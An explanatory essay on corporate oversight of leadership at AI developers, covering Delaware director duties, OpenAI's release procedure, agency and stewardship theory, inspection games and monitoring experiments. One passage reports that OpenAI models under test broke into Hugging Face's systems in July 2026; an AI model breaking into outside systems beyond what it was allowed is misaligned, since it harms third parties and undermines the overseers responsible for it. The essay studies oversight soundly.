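# How boards and safety teams at AI developers oversee company leadership

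## Who oversees whom inside an AI company

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable AI models and earn money by releasing them. Their leadership, meaning the chief executive and other senior executives, has commercial reasons to release models quickly, but releasing a model too early may cause irreversible damage. The overseers who check leadership include directors, board committees, safety staff, internal auditors at some companies, and the trustees of a separate trust at Anthropic. Their positions differ greatly, since directors can vote to dismiss the chief executive, while safety researchers are the chief executive's employees.

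### Who reports to whom

The board of directors is at the top of the company. It is a small group, and many of its members have other jobs and give the company only part of their time. Under *Directors and Officers*, a part of Delaware corporate law that governs the boards of many large American companies, the board either manages the company or directs the people who do. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. A company's charter can also let the holders of one class of stock elect some of the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects directors in this way.

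A board committee consists of one or more directors who handle part of the board's work, such as audit, pay or safety. The Delaware Code lets a committee exercise nearly all of the board's authority, except changing the bylaws or approving matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. But a committee has only the authority that the board's resolution or the bylaws grant it, so one company's safety committee may be able to stop a release while another's can only discuss it.

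The chief executive is the most senior person responsible for operations and answers to the board. But the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) notes that in some jurisdictions the chief executive may also sit on the board or even chair it.

Safety teams work below the chief executive and normally report through the ordinary management chain. They test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and watch for misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness team is an example, but the *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded it in July 2026, while OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A safety advisory group is a separate panel of senior staff from several departments that reads the test results and makes recommendations to leadership.

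*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses "internal audit" in its corporate governance sense, for a unit that tests whether the company's risk management works. The unit is separate from senior management and reports directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. Although people often use the phrase for any check a company carries out on itself, a safety team that tests a model is not doing internal audit in this narrower sense. An auditor would ask whether the safety team's tests are any good and whether anyone acts on the results.

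### What directors owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. Directors owe two such duties to the corporation and its stockholders. According to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*, the duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their personal interests ahead of the company's. It also requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior management follows them. The duty of care requires directors to make informed decisions, but courts step in only for gross negligence. A company's charter may free directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care, but never for a breach of the duty of loyalty.

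Courts also avoid judging the decisions themselves. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a choice that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted with care and in good faith. A board that releases a model or holds it back after an honest and informed discussion is therefore unlikely to lose a lawsuit brought by shareholders.

The directors of an ordinary company must ultimately act for the stockholders' benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Delaware first allowed the form in 2013, and the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen public benefit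 corporations that are publicly traded or plan to be soon.

This duty is weaker than it sounds. Directors owe no legal duty to the people the company affects or to the public. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

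A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A company short of capital took financing from two existing investors, whose stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85% once their debt converted into shares. Current and former stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal. The court held that in a sale of control, directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance all three interests, whereas directors of an ordinary company have to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. It dismissed the claims because the statute treats the duty as met when a decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgment would approve.

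The plaintiffs had complained mainly about the price, so nobody yet knows how a court would treat a board accused of neglecting its public purpose. But the test should protect directors who delay a profitable model on safety grounds, and probably also those who release it after looking at the same evidence.

### Five powers

Titles are a poor guide to what overseers can do. Five powers matter, and an overseer may have all, a few or none of them.

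- Getting information. A Delaware director may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, a right broader than a stockholder's, as the Delaware Business Court Insider's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) explains. Safety staff have no equivalent and see what the company lets them see. In practice much of what directors learn also comes through executives: OpenAI arranged for company leadership to brief its board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major releases.
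- Advising. Leadership hears the advice and remains free to reject it.
- Blocking a decision. OpenAI (2025) wrote, in an update on its voluntary commitments, that the same committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns.
- Setting pay and budgets. Safety work is expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. An executive who controls that budget can weaken a safeguard without ever overruling the people who asked for it.
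- Appointing and dismissing. Boards hire and fire executives, and executives hire and fire most of the people who test the models.

Overseers need both information and the authority to act on it. A board cannot use its power to block a release if it learns of the danger a week too late. Safety researchers have the opposite problem, because they often know the most about a model but have the least authority to make decisions about it.

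### One release, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains an unusually detailed public procedure, so readers can follow a model through the chain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still referred readers to it for the details of deployment governance, but by August, Constantin reported, OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI classifies a new model's capability as "High" if the model might give real help to someone with only basic training who wants to make a known biological weapon. Its rules forbid releasing such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

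1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. Everyone higher up depends on this report, so the power over information starts with the people who choose the tests and write up the results.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper research. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways in which harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work and the risk that remains.
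3. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. This is the power to advise and nothing more. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI spells out that the group has no ability to "filibuster".
4. The chief executive, or a person whom the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership also pays for the safeguards and appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. Three powers (to decide, to fund and to appoint) thus meet in one office.
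5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports from leadership. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course. And behind that stands the board's general power to replace the chief executive.

The last step gives the board the right to block a release but does not require its consent, so the safeguard works only if the directors learn enough, early enough, to use it. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) identified this weakness in an earlier version of the procedure. The board needs information to counterbalance the chief executive, but it gets that information from groups whose membership the chief executive controls. If the testers see a danger and the advisory group disagrees, the group can recommend no action. The 2025 text still let leadership appoint the advisory group, so the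 objection still applied.

OpenAI has since added earlier safety reviews. In July 2026, models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which showed that a model can cause harm before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. The advisory group "may" review these determinations, and the board committee oversees them. The added reviews create more occasions to object, but it is unclear from that wording whether anyone outside management takes part in a given review.

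### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which the IIA (2020) published as a revision of the "three lines of defense" and updated in September 2024. The first line is made up of the teams that make and deliver the product and own its risks. At an AI developer, these teams train and ship models. The second line is made up of specialists in risk, security, compliance or AI safety, who monitor, help and challenge the product teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two.

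The line numbers do not indicate a sequence, and one team can play first-line and second-line roles at once. The IIA strictly separates only internal audit from management. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and some financial regulators require this, but second-line staff are "never fully independent from management" whatever their reporting lines, because supporting and challenging the product teams is part of running the company. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the unit's plan and resources, and meets its head without executives present. Internal auditors stay out of management decisions because they could not independently assess their own work.

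By this standard, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs in the second line. Its members are company leaders, and it both oversees the design of the safety procedure and judges its results. That may be a sensible way to get expert advice, but a board that wants to know whether the procedure works needs to ask an internal or external auditor. Schuett reports that most listed companies use the three lines model and that it has critics. Its wide use does not prove that it prevents disasters.

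### Closeness, trust and divided interests

Anyone who designs oversight for an AI developer must decide how close the overseers should be to leadership, whether they should verify what leaders do or trust them, and what should happen when an overseer has interests of their own.

An overseer who works alongside executives hears about problems early and understands them better, but may also come to serve the people they are meant to check, which is known as capture. Schuett warns that even internal audit is vulnerable to it. Caputo would put more distance between safety teams and the chief executive through protection against dismissal, board approval of appointments and a fund that does not depend on the company's growth, and accepts that these measures would add friction. Distance is probably a bigger drawback at an AI developer than at most firms, because dangerous abilities can appear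 in a model unpredictably and go unnoticed, and the people best able to find and explain them usually work for the executives whom the board is supposed to check.

Overseers can monitor leaders through audits, independent information and the power to impose sanctions, or they can trust leaders' good faith and candour and work mainly through advice and a shared purpose. Delaware law allows for both. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, but the State of Delaware expects directors to read management's information critically. A fast pace of releases pushes directors towards trust. By 2025 OpenAI was releasing better models more often than ever, and had turned to automated tests partly to keep up. Part-time directors cannot examine every release at that pace, so they have to choose which claims to verify and which to trust.

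A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias an overseer's judgement. The usual remedies are disclosure and recusal, which means withdrawing from the decision. Conflict rules in company law are mostly meant for directors who might profit at the stockholders' expense. At an AI developer, a director whose interests match the stockholders' perfectly is a more awkward case, because decisions about safety also affect people outside the company. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most of the victims would have no shares, no vote and no standing to sue over how the board balanced their interests. Under the Delaware Code, owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when weighing profit against those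 people's safety, unless the same ownership would create a conflict in an ordinary company.

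## What theory says about monitoring and trusting leaders

Whether a board should verify what executives tell it or take their word depends on what motivates the executives and how they react to scrutiny. Economists and management scholars have developed theories about both. Most of these theories are about ordinary companies and all of them simplify heavily, so they cannot predict how a particular chief executive will behave. They can still help a board identify which facts it must get right to choose sensibly.

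### Agency theory

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. In an ordinary company, the stockholders are the principal and the top managers are the agent. If both sides pursue their own interests, the managers will sometimes put theirs ahead of the stockholders'. Even an honest chief executive may enjoy running a bigger company or beating a rival at the stockholders' expense.

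Agency costs are the total price of this arrangement, and they have three parts:

- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line. Jensen and Meckling include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules here as well as inspection.
- Bonding costs are what the agent spends to reassure the principal. A chief executive who hires an outside laboratory to test a model before release, and agrees in advance to publish the results, is bonding.
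- The residual loss is the damage that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best.

Agency theory says that owners should stop monitoring managers once another audit costs more than it saves. If an audit costs 3 and would cut the residual loss by 2, the owners are better off without it. So the theory does not recommend watching managers as closely as possible, although people often take it that way.

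Jensen and Meckling analysed only owners and top managers, but they thought the agency problem existed in every organisation, including universities and co-operatives, and at every level of management. By that reasoning, the overseers at an AI developer are agents too. A director may want to keep a well-paid seat, and a head of safety may want a larger team.

Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations control the problem by having some people initiate and carry out a decision while others ratify it and monitor the results. They expected to find this division in non-profits and partnerships as well as in companies. OpenAI's release procedure only partly separates these roles, because the chief executive both runs the teams that build a model and approves its release.

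### Stewardship theory

Jensen and Meckling opened their paper by quoting Adam Smith, who compares company directors to the stewards of a rich man, who neglect small matters because the money is not theirs. Stewardship theorists use "steward" to mean the opposite, someone who identifies with the organisation's purpose and gets more satisfaction from serving it than from personal gain. Controls designed for a self-seeking manager slow down and insult such a person.

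In *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory*, Donaldson and Davis tested the two views on whether the chief executive should also chair the board. Agency theorists want a different person in each job so that someone can check the chief executive. Stewardship theorists want one person in both because they think a capable leader works best with undivided authority. The results did not support agency theory and gave stewardship theory some support. This is limited evidence for an AI developer, since the test covered only one feature of boards and measured success by shareholders' returns.

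In a fuller version of the theory, from 1997, the relationship depends on choices by both the manager and the board. A manager is more likely to act as a steward if they value achievement more than pay, identify strongly with the organisation, and lead through expertise and personal respect more than rank. Stewards also do better where people expect to share responsibility than where they expect to obey. The board chooses whether to treat the manager as an agent or as a steward.

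| | Leader acts as a self-interested agent | Leader acts as a steward |
|---|---|---|
| **Board monitors** | Each side guards against the other, and the board keeps its losses low | The leader feels distrusted and grows frustrated |
| **Board trusts** | The leader exploits the trust, and the board feels betrayed | Both sides pursue the same purpose, and performance is at its best |

The two mismatches do different amounts of harm. If monitoring a steward loses 1 unit of value and trusting a self-seeker loses 20 (invented numbers), the board should trust its chief executive only when it is more than about 95% sure that the executive is a steward (20 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.95). A cautious board will therefore monitor even a chief executive it thinks well of.

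Stewardship theorists can answer that the leader's type is not fixed. A steward whose board is suspicious may stop volunteering effort and start behaving like the manager the board feared, and the board will then conclude that it was right to be suspicious. Researchers have used laboratory experiments to test how often this happens.

### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

Adams and Ferreira (2005) show in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that monitoring can backfire even when the chief executive is entirely self-interested rather than loyal. In their model, the board both advises the chief executive and monitors, which here means taking over a decision and imposing the directors' choice. The chief executive likes advice and hates losing control. Directors do both jobs better when they are well informed, but they depend on the chief executive for information about the company.

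1. The stockholders choose how independent the board will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Independent directors find it easier to stand up to the chief executive, so they monitor harder.
2. The chief executive learns which group of projects deserves study and decides whether to tell the directors. There is some chance that the directors find out on their own.
3. The directors have time to study only one group of projects. If they know which group matters, they discover the best project in it. If they don't know, their work yields nothing useful.
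4. The directors decide how hard to monitor. Informed directors monitor harder, since they gain more from getting their way.
5. If the monitoring succeeds, the board picks the project. Otherwise the chief executive picks it after hearing the board's advice, and leans towards a personal favourite.

The important choice comes in step 2, when the chief executive decides whether to share information with the board. Sharing it brings better advice but raises the risk of losing control. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive tells the board everything if its independence is below a certain cut-off and nothing if it is above.

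Let V be the uncertainty about the best project when the board is uninformed, v the smaller uncertainty that remains after good advice, and b how much the chief executive values being in control. The cut-off is (V − v) ÷ (v × (b − v)), provided b is larger than v. It falls as b rises, so a chief executive who cares more about control will confide only in a weaker board.

An example with invented values shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the chief executive's project preferences differ only slightly from the stockholders' (by 0.05 in the model's units), so that V is 0.083 and v is 0.016. If b is 10, the cut-off is about 0.42. This chief executive tells a board at 0.42 everything and a fully independent board nothing. If the directors have no other source of information, the friendlier board also takes control about three times as often, because it knows enough to make that worthwhile.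 The stockholders' expected loss from a poorly chosen project is about 0.018 with the friendlier board and 0.086 with the independent one.

A friendly board is not always better for stockholders, though. A chief executive who cares little about control will tell even a fully independent board everything. If the chief executive cares a great deal about control and would confide only in a very weak board, stockholders may prefer independent directors who rely on what they can find out themselves. That option should be more attractive when safety staff can speak directly to the board.

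Adams and Ferreira leave out contracts that punish a chief executive for withholding information, reasoning that part-time directors may not know what to ask for. This is only partly true of AI developers. OpenAI's directors know that every major model should come with a Capabilities Report, so they can demand one. But they cannot demand a report on a danger that nobody has listed, so they still depend on someone being willing to tell them about it.

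Adams and Ferreira also consider separating the jobs of advising and monitoring, as some European countries do with management and supervisory boards. A chief executive can be frank with advisers who have no power to interfere. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee brings some of this separation to a single board. Separation seems less suitable for safety, because it protects candour only while the advisers keep what they hear from the monitors, and the monitors need to know if a model is dangerous.

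### The right to decide and control over the decision

A board with the legal right to stop a release may still have little influence over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows little about the alternatives may pick something worse, and so will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

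Suppose the board has a probability E of learning what each option would bring, and the manager has a probability e. The board's best option is worth B to it. The manager's favourite is worth only αB to the board, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as their interests come closer together. Before subtracting the cost of its own work, the board can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The first term covers cases where the board is informed and gets its way. The second covers cases where only the manager is informed and the board approves the proposal.

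If B = 100, α = 0.5, E = 0.2 and e = 0.9 (again, invented numbers), the board can expect 20 + 36 = 56. The board holds all the formal authority but controls the outcome only 20% of the time. The manager controls it 72% of the time, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act.

If the board works harder and raises E to 0.5 while the manager's effort stays the same, the board's expected value rises to 72.5. In the model, however, a manager who expects to be overruled more often has less reason to investigate. If e drops to 0.3 as a result, the board's expected value is only 57.5, and it loses nearly all of the gain.

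Aghion and Tirole limit this logic to cases where people have to search for good options that nobody can describe in advance. When both sides already know what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, closer checking makes the agent behave better.

AI developers face both situations. Skipping a required test, deleting a bad result and misreporting a score are known wrongs, and on this account a board can check for them as closely as it likes. Looking for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of takes initiative, which tight control may discourage. But this argument is harder to apply to AI developers, because Aghion and Tirole's manager searches to gain a private benefit. An executive who wants to ship a model may gain little from discovering a reason not to, and so may have little initiative for the board to discourage.

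Overload and urgency shift real authority from superiors to subordinates without any change in the rules. An overloaded superior investigates each proposal less. Urgency has the same effect, and Aghion and Tirole model it through the time left before a product becomes obsolete. When that time is short, a superior who finds a better project has little time to profit from it, so they have less reason to investigate and are more likely to approve a proposal after a quick look. Aghion and Tirole also sketch, without a full proof, how a manager might exploit this by submitting an unwelcome project late. If a model's safety results reach the board just before the launch date, the timing alone is a reason to examine them more closely.

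They also describe a halfway arrangement, in which a subordinate needs no approval to begin a project but the superior may stop it afterwards at some cost. A sensible superior steps in only when the expected damage exceeds the cost of reversal. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is in roughly this position, since it can reverse a release decision but the company doesn't need its approval to make one. The committee's power is probably greatest before launch. Its legal right stays the same afterwards, but there are fewer occasions when using it makes sense. Withdrawing a model is expensive once customers have built products on it, and a company that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall them.

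Authority also affects what subordinates say. In the model, a subordinate informs a superior only if the superior's likely choice suits the subordinate well enough. When their interests are far apart, the subordinate stays quiet for fear of being overruled. A subordinate with the right to decide doesn't have this fear and shares more. Adams and Ferreira reach a similar conclusion, and the reasoning also applies between a chief executive and staff. A safety researcher who expects the chief executive to dismiss a concern may never write it up, whereas a safety team with its own right to pause a test would risk less by explaining why. Aghion and Tirole doubt that the independent agent's openness would survive in richer versions of the model, so the point about safety teams is only a suggestion.

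A superior can get some of the benefits of delegation without giving up any rights by building a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters. An AI company's board could leave pricing and ordinary product choices to management and step in where a model might cause severe harm. But a new board does not have this reputation yet, because it takes repeated dealings to build.

### When the overseer and the leader make a deal

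In the models so far, overseers at least try to serve the people who appointed them. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, drops that assumption. He argues mainly that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information passed up the hierarchy.

In the simplest case, a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor finds evidence that would hurt the agent and that the principal cannot see. The agent offers the supervisor something in return for silence, and both gain if the supervisor accepts. The principal can prevent this by making an honest report worth more to the supervisor than the agent's offer. Suppose that silence about a failed safety test is worth 10 to the chief executive, but the best favour on offer is worth only 4 to the head of testing. The board then has to make honesty worth more than 4 to the head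 of testing. Anything that makes favours harder to deliver reduces the reward needed for honesty.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model by distinguishing agreements between the supervisor and the agent to misreport what the supervisor found from agreements, made beforehand, that the supervisor will not look. They find that a principal can ignore agreements not to look if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Thorough testing of an AI model is expensive, so a developer's board probably cannot count on that exception. It would have to ask which tests the safety team left out as well as whether the reported results are true. A missing test is harder to notice than a false report because there is no finding to suppress.

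Leaders at an AI developer can reward the people who oversee them without paying them. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can already grant reappointment to the Safety Advisory Group each year. Computing budgets and access to unreleased models could serve the same purpose. Theoretical models of such bargains also assume that both sides know they are making one. But overseers and leaders who work together for years may come to see things the same way without any bargain. Rewarding honest reporting would do little to change that, because the overseers would already believe their reports were honest.

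### A worked inspection game

Game theorists study questions like how often a board should audit a leader it does not fully trust. They use inspection games, in which one side checks whether the other follows the rules. The numbers below are hypothetical.

A leader knows of a safety problem and can report it or hide it. If the leader hides it, they gain 2 if the board does not audit and lose 8 if it does. If the leader reports it, they neither gain nor lose. The board loses 1 by auditing, but if the leader is hiding the problem, the audit prevents a loss of 20.

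| | Board audits | Board does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader hides the problem** | Leader −8, board −1 | Leader +2, board −20 |
| **Leader reports the problem** | Leader 0, board −1 | Leader 0, board 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the board always audited, the leader would always report, and the board would be spending money on audits that found nothing. If it stopped auditing, the leader would start hiding things. The stable solution is for both sides to be unpredictable by using mixed strategies, which Rasmusen (2005) defines as rules that give each available action a probability. In equilibrium, each side's probabilities leave the other side indifferent between its actions.

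If the board audits with probability p, a leader who hides the problem expects 2 × (1 − p) − 8 × p = 2 − 10p. Reporting the problem gives the leader 0, so the leader is indifferent when p = 0.2. If the leader hides the problem with probability q, an audit lowers the board's payoff by 1, and not auditing lowers it by 20q on average. The board is therefore indifferent when q = 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05. The board audits 20% of the time and the leader hides the problem 5% of the time.

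In this equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the board raises the leader's loss from 8 to 18, the leader still hides problems 5% of the time, but the board needs to audit only 10% of the time instead of 20%. To reduce hiding, the board has to make audits cheaper or more valuable to itself.

Next, suppose that auditing discourages people from reporting problems voluntarily, as stewardship theorists fear. Each audit still costs 1 in money, but the board also loses warnings worth 2. The total loss per audit is now 3, so q rises to 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. The audit rate stays at 20% because the leader's payoffs haven't changed. Hiding is three times as common, and the board's average loss rises from 1 to 3.

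That apparent case for trust depends on the board deciding about each audit as it comes. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also studies an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it. If the board in this example binds itself to audit 21% of the time, a leader who hides a problem expects to lose 0.1 and so has no reason to do it. The board's average loss falls to 0.21, or to 0.63 if each audit also damages candour. Both are far below its average loss when it decides case by case.

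The board may struggle to keep its promise to audit. Once the leader reports honestly, audits find nothing, and directors will be tempted to cancel the next one. It would help to have an audit plan that the chief executive cannot cut and the board cannot quietly drop, and a penalty that the leader believes the board would impose. If the leader's loss on being caught is only 2, the board has to audit about half the time. Boards also cannot assume that they will be able to punish a leader. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023, and he was back within days.

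### How the assumptions fit AI developers

Agency theorists assume that managers pursue their own interests, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic profess a public mission. The conflict remains even if these leaders are sincere. A chief executive who believes that the world will be safer if their company leads the field has a selfless reason to release models early, and perhaps to play down a bad test result. Such a person fits the definition of a steward, since they identify completely with the organisation's purpose, so a board that looked only for greed would miss the problem.

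The theories were also designed for losses that fall on the owners. In the inspection game, the board audits to avoid a loss of 20. Suppose the hidden problem would do 200 of damage, of which the company would bear only 20. A board that counted all the damage would be willing to audit at much lower levels of suspicion, and the equilibrium rate of hiding would be 0.5% instead of 5%. Aligning executives' interests with stockholders' doesn't narrow this gap, because stockholders don't bear the other 180 either. A public benefit corporation's duty to weigh the interests of affected people should lead its directors to count more of the damage, although those people cannot enforce the duty.

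Irreversible errors are a problem for both theories. A board normally learns whether it has hired a steward by trusting the person a little and watching what happens, which works only if the board can survive misplaced trust. Monitoring is also less effective when it comes late. If an audit has only a 50% chance of finding the problem before the harm occurs, it averts an average harm of 10 instead of 20, and hiding in the original game rises from 5% to 10%. Averages are also a poor guide when a single failure could kill thousands of people, because later good decisions can't make up for it.

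### The best case for trust, and the reply

The best argument for trust-based oversight holds even if leaders are no better than most people. At an AI developer, the most important information is often a hunch or an odd result one researcher has noticed. No auditor can write a checklist for dangers nobody has discovered, so the board will hear about these observations only if people choose to report them. Adams and Ferreira, as well as Aghion and Tirole, show that self-interested people may stop sharing what they know when they expect the listener to overrule them. Directors who monitor would then know more about familiar risks but less about new ones, which may be more dangerous.

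Agency theorists reasonably reply that the board cannot see who is a steward, and that a leader with something to hide has every reason to talk like one. Verification therefore benefits honest leaders by distinguishing them from dishonest ones. Jensen and Meckling argued that managers would voluntarily hire independent auditors to vouch for their reports. Fama and Jensen expected to find some people checking the decisions of others even in non-profits, where people also profess a mission. An audit held on a fixed schedule, whoever is in charge, implies no accusation, so it should harm candour less than one prompted by suspicion.

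The reply is convincing for anything that a board can specify in advance, such as whether staff ran the required tests and reported the results accurately. Trusting leaders on those points saves little and risks a lot. The reply is weaker for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Audits then have nothing definite to check, so the board has to rely on people coming forward, and how it treats them matters a great deal. In the inspection game, the leader lost nothing by reporting a problem. If the board punishes leaders who report, so that an honest leader loses 1, hiding becomes relatively more attractive, and the board has to audit 30% of the time instead of 20% to keep the leader indifferent between hiding and reporting.

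## Experiments on monitoring, trust and biased overseers

Stewardship theorists fear that close monitoring will make a leader stop trying, while agency theorists expect a leader who isn't monitored to take advantage. A board needs to know how common each reaction is and how much harm it does. A randomised trial on real chief executives would be almost impossible to run, so the evidence comes from experiments with students, call-centre workers and pollution auditors.

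### The hidden costs of control

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had students play a game in pairs. One player, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to the other player, the principal. The principal received two points for each one the agent gave. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game.

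Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when they were free to choose. Purely selfish agents would have given nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have imposed the minimum. At the two lower minimums, control left principals worse off on average. At the highest, the forced contributions roughly made up for the lost generosity. Most of the agents who gave less under control said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

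Whether control increases the total that agents give depends on how many of them are selfish and how much less the generous ones give when controlled. As an invented example, suppose control forces every agent to give at least 10 points. Selfish agents give 0 when free, and generous agents give 30 when free but only 20 when controlled. Control then gains 10 points from each selfish agent and loses 10 from each generous one, so it increases the total only if more than half of the agents are selfish. If generous agents drop only to 25, control increases the total when more than a third are selfish. Control can therefore make generous agents give less and still be a better policy than trust.

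In *Hidden costs of control: four repetitions and an extension* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions of the experiment with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in all. Agents again tended to hold back when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*, lists theirs as the only repetition of the study and gives the outcome as "mixed". That seems fair, because they confirmed the psychological effect but not the advice people often draw from it, that principals do better by trusting.

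In the game, the principal sets a minimum that the agent cannot go below, so the principal has nothing to check. A board does something similar when it tells management to run at least a certain set of safety tests on every model. The experiment suggests a danger that staff who would have done more will treat the minimum as all that anyone expects. A low minimum is the worst case, because it offends people and guarantees little. The experiment is less relevant to audits, where leaders are free to act and auditors check afterwards what they did.

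The stakes are also much higher for a chief executive. A student who felt insulted saved money by punishing the principal, while a chief executive who did less safety work out of resentment would put the company and their own job at risk. But the students were strangers who made one anonymous choice, and a chief executive deals with the same directors for years and can make their work harder in many small ways. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

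### Checking people at work

In the call-centre experiment, the employer checked whether workers told the truth, which is closer to what an auditor does. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) worked with a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. Employees earned more when more people agreed to give, so they had a reason to record refusals as pledges. The company called back some of the supposed donors to catch this. For the experiment, it varied how much of the checking employees could see, and made enough extra calls to measure how much they actually cheated.

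The experiment tested the "rational cheater" model, in which employees cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. Nagin and colleagues found that a significant fraction of employees behaved this way, cheating more when they saw less checking, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the checking rate. The employees who took most advantage of weaker checks tended to think that the employer treated people unfairly.

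These results give some support to both theories of leadership. The employer had rational cheaters and honest workers doing the same job for the same pay, and it could not have told them apart in advance, as agency theorists would expect. But employees who felt fairly treated also tended to be more honest, which fits stewardship theory. The experiment did not manipulate employees' opinions of the company, however, so this link may instead arise because people who are inclined to cheat are also inclined to resent their employer.

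The extra calls may be the most useful part of the design for a board. The company learned the true rate of cheating only because it made more calls than employees realised. A board whose routine audits find no problems cannot tell whether leaders are honest or have learned what the auditors check. An occasional deeper check on a few releases would help it tell the difference.

People may also behave worse in areas that nobody is checking. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of their work. Monitoring improved quality only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made the students substantially less punctual whether the penalties were harsh or not. Theft did not change, and about 10% of the students stole coins overall. At an AI developer, a board that audited test reports closely might similarly get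 accurate but late reports. It might also hear less about worries that don't belong in a report. Extending the result from punctuality to candour is a guess, but people can quietly become less punctual or less candid without breaking a rule.

Pay can have side effects like these even without monitoring. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* covers more than 6,500 calls to donors by more than 80 workers. Some received a fixed wage, and others were paid according to how their results compared with their colleagues'. The second group was more productive, but comparative pay also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. A developer that ranked its safety researchers by how many dangers they found, or its product teams by how quickly they shipped, would take the same risk.

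Senior staff may not react as telephone workers do. In *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe ran an eight-month experiment on airline captains, testing monitoring, feedback, targets and rewards that benefit others. Captains are about the closest group to executives that experimenters have studied. They have expert knowledge, work largely out of their managers' sight and can do great harm if they make a mistake, but they have much less power over their employer than a chief executive does. Gosnell and colleagues note that evidence on the causal effects of management practices is scarce, especially for highly skilled workers.

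### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In all of these experiments, the people being monitored had no power over their monitors. A call-centre worker, for example, could not dismiss the person who rang the donors back. The chief executive of an AI developer, however, can often dismiss the people who test the models, or at least set their budget. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an attempt to fix a similar arrangement for monitoring industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

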